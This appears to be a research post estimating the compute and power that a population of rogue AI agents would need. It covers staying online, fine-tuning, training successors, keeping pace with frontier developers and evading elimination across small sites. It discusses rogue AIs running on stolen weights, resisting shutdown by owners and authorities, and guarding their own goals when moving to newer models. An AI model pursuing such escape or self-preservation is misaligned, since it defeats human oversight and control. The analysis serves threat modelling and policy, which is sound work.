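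A million rogue agents could do a great deal in a world with no other AI systems, but companies and governments would be running much larger populations of newer models and could use some of them to find and counter the rogue agents.

OpenAI's published figures show its chip fleet growing from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* interprets these figures as IT power. Cooling and losses would raise the latest one to about 2.3–2.7 GW of facility power. A 35 MW site running a million rogue agents would draw about 1.4% as much. Its computing capacity, about 42,000 H100-equivalents, would be roughly 2% of what OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

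The fleet has also tripled each year. To keep the same share, a rogue AI would have to expand from 35 MW to about 945 MW in three years, which would require a gigawatt campus or dozens of smaller sites. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that OpenAI told investors in an April 2026 memo that it expected to have a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027 and about 30 GW by 2030. OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and 7–8 GW in 2027. OpenAI wrote the memo to show that it was ahead of Anthropic, so its projections deserve some caution, but it has signed contracts for a good part of the growth. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had passed its goal of securing 10 GW in the United States, nearly three years early. A 35 MW deployment would be about a third of one percent of a 10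 GW fleet.

Hard tasks increase a rogue AI's disadvantage against a developer with more hardware. One of AISI's exercises took 12 million tokens for each day of expert work. At that rate, a million human-equivalent workers would need 140,000 to 300,000 GB300s and 0.3–0.9 GW of power, although the requirement may be lower if AISI's totals include much cached input. A developer with fifty times the hardware could also use fifty times as much computation on a single problem.

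Competition for chips may also increase. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If supply kept growing at that rate, a rogue population of constant size would use a share of the world's capacity that fell by two thirds to three quarters each year.

These comparisons matter less if the AI is not in a direct contest. A company with 2 GW of chips uses nearly all of them for training, research and customers. A rogue AI that only wants to keep running has to withstand only the small share of those chips, and of the world's police and security agencies, that is used against rogue AIs, so it does not have to match the company's whole fleet.

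Some participants in online debates about rogue replication take a position between the two cases. They think governments could deny rogue AIs access to most GPUs, and that access would shrink further as countries handled new chips more carefully, but that eliminating the last rogue AIs would be very hard. One participant said they did not believe rogue AIs could hold 5% of all GPUs. Another pointed out that a larger population of rogue AIs is easier to detect.

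The hardware estimates support this position. A million agents on GB300s would use only about 0.26% of the AI capacity running at the end of 2025, so a large population could still be shut out of more than 99% of the supply. Eliminating rogue AIs would require finding every installation, including the smallest, which draws about 15 kilowatts. Keeping their share small is easier because a few companies own most of the world's capacity.

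### What self-improvement would require

The rogue AIs Ånestrand describes can improve themselves only by fine-tuning and by writing better scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions. Training a new model, or inventing a better way to train one, takes much more computing power but doesn't always require a frontier developer's campus.

Fine-tuning adjusts an existing model with a small amount of further training. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to another model. Training V4 Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on that many tokens takes 6 × 49 billion × 4 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, that is about 800 H100-hours, compared with 347 million for a run of Grok 4's size.

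Memory sets a higher minimum, because updating every weight means storing gradients and other running totals, commonly about 16 bytes per parameter. For V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters, this takes 26 TB, which is more than one GB300 rack holds but well within the capacity of two. Two racks draw about 430 kilowatts of facility power. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less. Hardware is therefore a minor obstacle to fine-tuning, even for a very large model.

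It is less clear how much fine-tuning can achieve. Among methods that need little compute, training on a stronger model's outputs brings the largest gains, but an AI that already runs the strongest model it can get cannot do this. Epoch AI also notes that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in that training is inference, so hardware that serves agents would suit it fairly well.

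An AI could also use its own outputs to train a smaller copy and run more agents on the same hardware. In the R1 experiments, a version with 32 billion active parameters scored 62.1% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 71.5% for the original, which has 37 billion. A version with 7 billion scored 49.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Mathematics scores fell less, from 97.3% for the original to 83.9% for the smallest version. The amount of hardware saved therefore depends on how narrow the smaller copy's work is.

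#### Inventing better training methods

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, he estimated the total computation used for the original paper's experiments and the speed of the researchers' hardware.

Many of the requirements were tiny. The experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 at 40% utilisation could do in 28 hours. A quarter of the innovations took almost no total computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculations and needed only short tests. Some of those tests still used many chips at once. The tests of ZeRO, a method of dividing a training job between GPUs, needed the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

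Barnett then counted how many of the 36 would have been possible under a limit on computing power. About half would have been possible with at most eight H100s, which draw about 15 kilowatts in a small building. About half would also have been possible with no more total operations than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He thinks these counts overstate the effect of such limits, because researchers with less computing power would run smaller experiments or let them run for longer.

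The requirements are growing, though. Among innovations that took more than a trivial amount of computation, the total computation rose about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware rose about 2.1-fold. If both trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Those H100s would run for roughly a month, draw 1.4–2.0 MW, and take up only 2.4% of the million-agent site.

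These figures describe successful experiments in published papers. They omit failed attempts, much of the later large-scale testing, post-training (which includes reinforcement learning), and everything that closed companies keep secret. The omissions could be large, since Denain and Wu found that three developers spent more than three quarters of their research computing on work other than final training runs. The study is good evidence that a small site could discover something useful, but much weaker evidence that it could match a frontier developer's research programme.

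If a rogue AI's discovery became public, its rivals would benefit too. Epoch AI points out that some innovations, including the transformer, save proportionally more computation in larger training runs. The developers with the biggest clusters might therefore gain the most.

#### Training a new model

The table applies the earlier procedure to Epoch AI's training estimates, assuming 40% utilisation. The last column assumes that the million-agent site stops serving agents and uses all of its 42,000 H100-equivalents for the training run. The index is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

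| Model | Index score | Training compute | H100s for a 100-day run | Time on the million-agent site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 146 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,200 | 3 days |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 148 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,700 | 4 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 19,000 | 45 days |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 147 | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 145,000 | 11 months |
| Largest run of mid-2026, extrapolated | – | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 720,000 | 4.7 years |

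V3.2, released five months after Grok 4, scored about the same with less than a hundredth of the estimated training computation. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so the true ratio could be quite different. Even so, training a model close to the 2025 frontier did not require a frontier-scale campus. A 100-day training run of V3.2's size needs about 2 MW.

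The experiments before the final run would add to this. If the final run used between a tenth and a quarter of all research computing, a developer could complete the whole programme in a year on 1,300 to 3,300 H100s, drawing about 2–7 MW. Those shares are based on spending, so they only roughly indicate how much computation each part used.

Standard training methods need all the chips on one fast network, so a population of rogue agents scattered over a hundred small sites could keep running but could not train a model this way. To train a new model, a rogue AI would have to bring thousands of chips together and give up one of the main advantages of small sites.

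The other condition is access to richer developers' work. DeepSeek and Moonshot could learn from a large body of published research, and Anthropic has accused both of training on Claude's outputs. If frontier companies restricted access to their models and stopped publishing, the same results would cost more.

### How quickly a fixed model falls behind

A rogue AI that never trained a successor would stay at the same level of ability while other models improved. The time open-weight models take to catch up with frontier models shows how long it might stay competitive, because anyone with enough hardware can run open-weight models.

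Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the best models of any kind for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day's best open-weight model, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, instead of within the margin of error, the gap grew to six months. Open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

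The true lag is probably longer. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones, and that companies with closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares public and private benchmarks, found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Applying that factor to Epoch AI's results would give a lag of nearly eight to twelve months. But poor service from the companies that host open-weight models may exaggerate the difference on private tests. On a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months.

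In Ånestrand's scenario, written a year before Epoch AI's measurement, the open release comes about six months after the first capable model, a gap well within this range.

A rogue AI with stolen frontier weights would therefore start level with the frontier, and open-weight models would catch up with it in roughly four to twelve months. It could then switch to a newer open-weight model instead of training one, much as Agent-2 replaces most of the rogue AIs in the scenario. This would keep it a steady distance behind the frontier at little cost, as long as companies kept releasing weights and it had enough hardware to run larger models. The argument that a rogue AI would be stuck with an ageing model is strong only if one of those conditions fails.

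Another obstacle is that a new model might not share the old one's goals, so an AI that cared about those goals might not want to hand over its hardware. Fine-tuning the new model to adopt them would take little computing power, but nobody knows how reliably it would work.

An AI that kept its old model would also earn less over time. Suppose an agent earns $3,000 a year from ordinary digital work. If the price of that work fell 13-fold a year, as the price of a given level of AI performance has, the agent would earn about $230 the next year, less than the roughly $300 its hardware and electricity cost. Income that does not depend on the market price of AI labour would fall less.

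#### How developers with less computing power keep up

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI considers three ways companies with so much less to spend might keep up: inventing better methods faster than their rivals, copying rivals' methods, and training on the outputs of rivals' models.

The paper argues that the poorer companies are unlikely to invent faster, since experiments need computing power and the richer companies can pay more for researchers. Copying does work, as when a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But the copier still has to run its own training, which takes months, and the richer companies can copy too.

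Training on a stronger model's outputs helps most. Olmo 3, which was trained using this technique as part of a larger method, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. From this and other scattered evidence, Epoch AI guesses that the technique cuts the computing power needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than the one it learned from kept the same range of abilities.

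A rogue AI with 42,000 H100-equivalents would have about a fiftieth of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, a gap about five times as large as that of a company facing a tenfold gap. Its one advantage over such a company might be that it could use its whole site for research, with no customers to serve. If OpenAI used half of its fleet for research, the gap in research computing would be about 25-fold. A frontier developer can also run more and better AI researchers, which Epoch AI expects to matter much more within a few years.

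### The site that each goal requires

A rogue AI's goals determine which of these comparisons apply to it. The figures below are for facility power in late 2026 unless the table gives another date.

| Goal | Power needed | Confidence in the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one replica of V4 Pro or K3 running | 15–24 kW | High |
| Earn money or do harm with 1,000 to 100,000 agents on V4 Pro | 35 kW to 5 MW | Moderate |
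| Run a million agents on V4 Pro | 35–52 MW | Moderate |
| Fine-tune a model of V4 Pro's size | Under 0.5 MW | Fairly high |
| Develop a new model comparable to DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2–7 MW for a year | Low to moderate |
| Match the largest training run | 0.4–0.8 GW | Moderate |
| Match OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 | 2.3–2.7 GW | Fairly high |

The hardware figures are most reliable for running one replica, because companies have loaded these models on servers of that size and published the results. The figures do not show whether an AI could keep the server running against the wishes of its owner, its host and the authorities.

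The hardware needed to earn money or do harm is harder to estimate because these goals depend more on what each agent can do than on how many agents there are. A few dozen agents may be enough for an attack the model is able to carry out, and they would fit on a handful of servers. When one copy of the model can't carry out an attack, a thousand copies will often fail for the same reason. Watching large campuses is therefore less likely to be sufficient for these goals than for the others in the table.

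A rogue AI that aimed to compete with frontier developers would need power on the scale of their campuses, and that amount grows every year. It could in principle spread its agents over many buildings, but it would still need gigawatts in total. Training its own frontier model by standard methods would require hundreds of megawatts at one site or a few closely linked ones. The AI would also need several hundred thousand of the newest chips, which the largest companies are competing to get.

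Whether a rogue AI would need a training-scale campus to train a successor depends on how good the successor has to be. Training a model to match last year's open-weight releases would take a few megawatts in one place, but the AI could usually get a better model by downloading one of this year's. Its main reasons to train from scratch would be to control the new model's goals from the start or to replace open-weight releases if they had stopped. Training a model that beats the frontier would take a campus unless the AI found a much more efficient training method that its rivals lacked.

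The figures for agent populations assume GB300 racks, and they would change most if rogue AIs could get only older chips. With only H200s, a million agents would need from about 100 MW with well-tuned software to a gigawatt campus with poorly tuned software.
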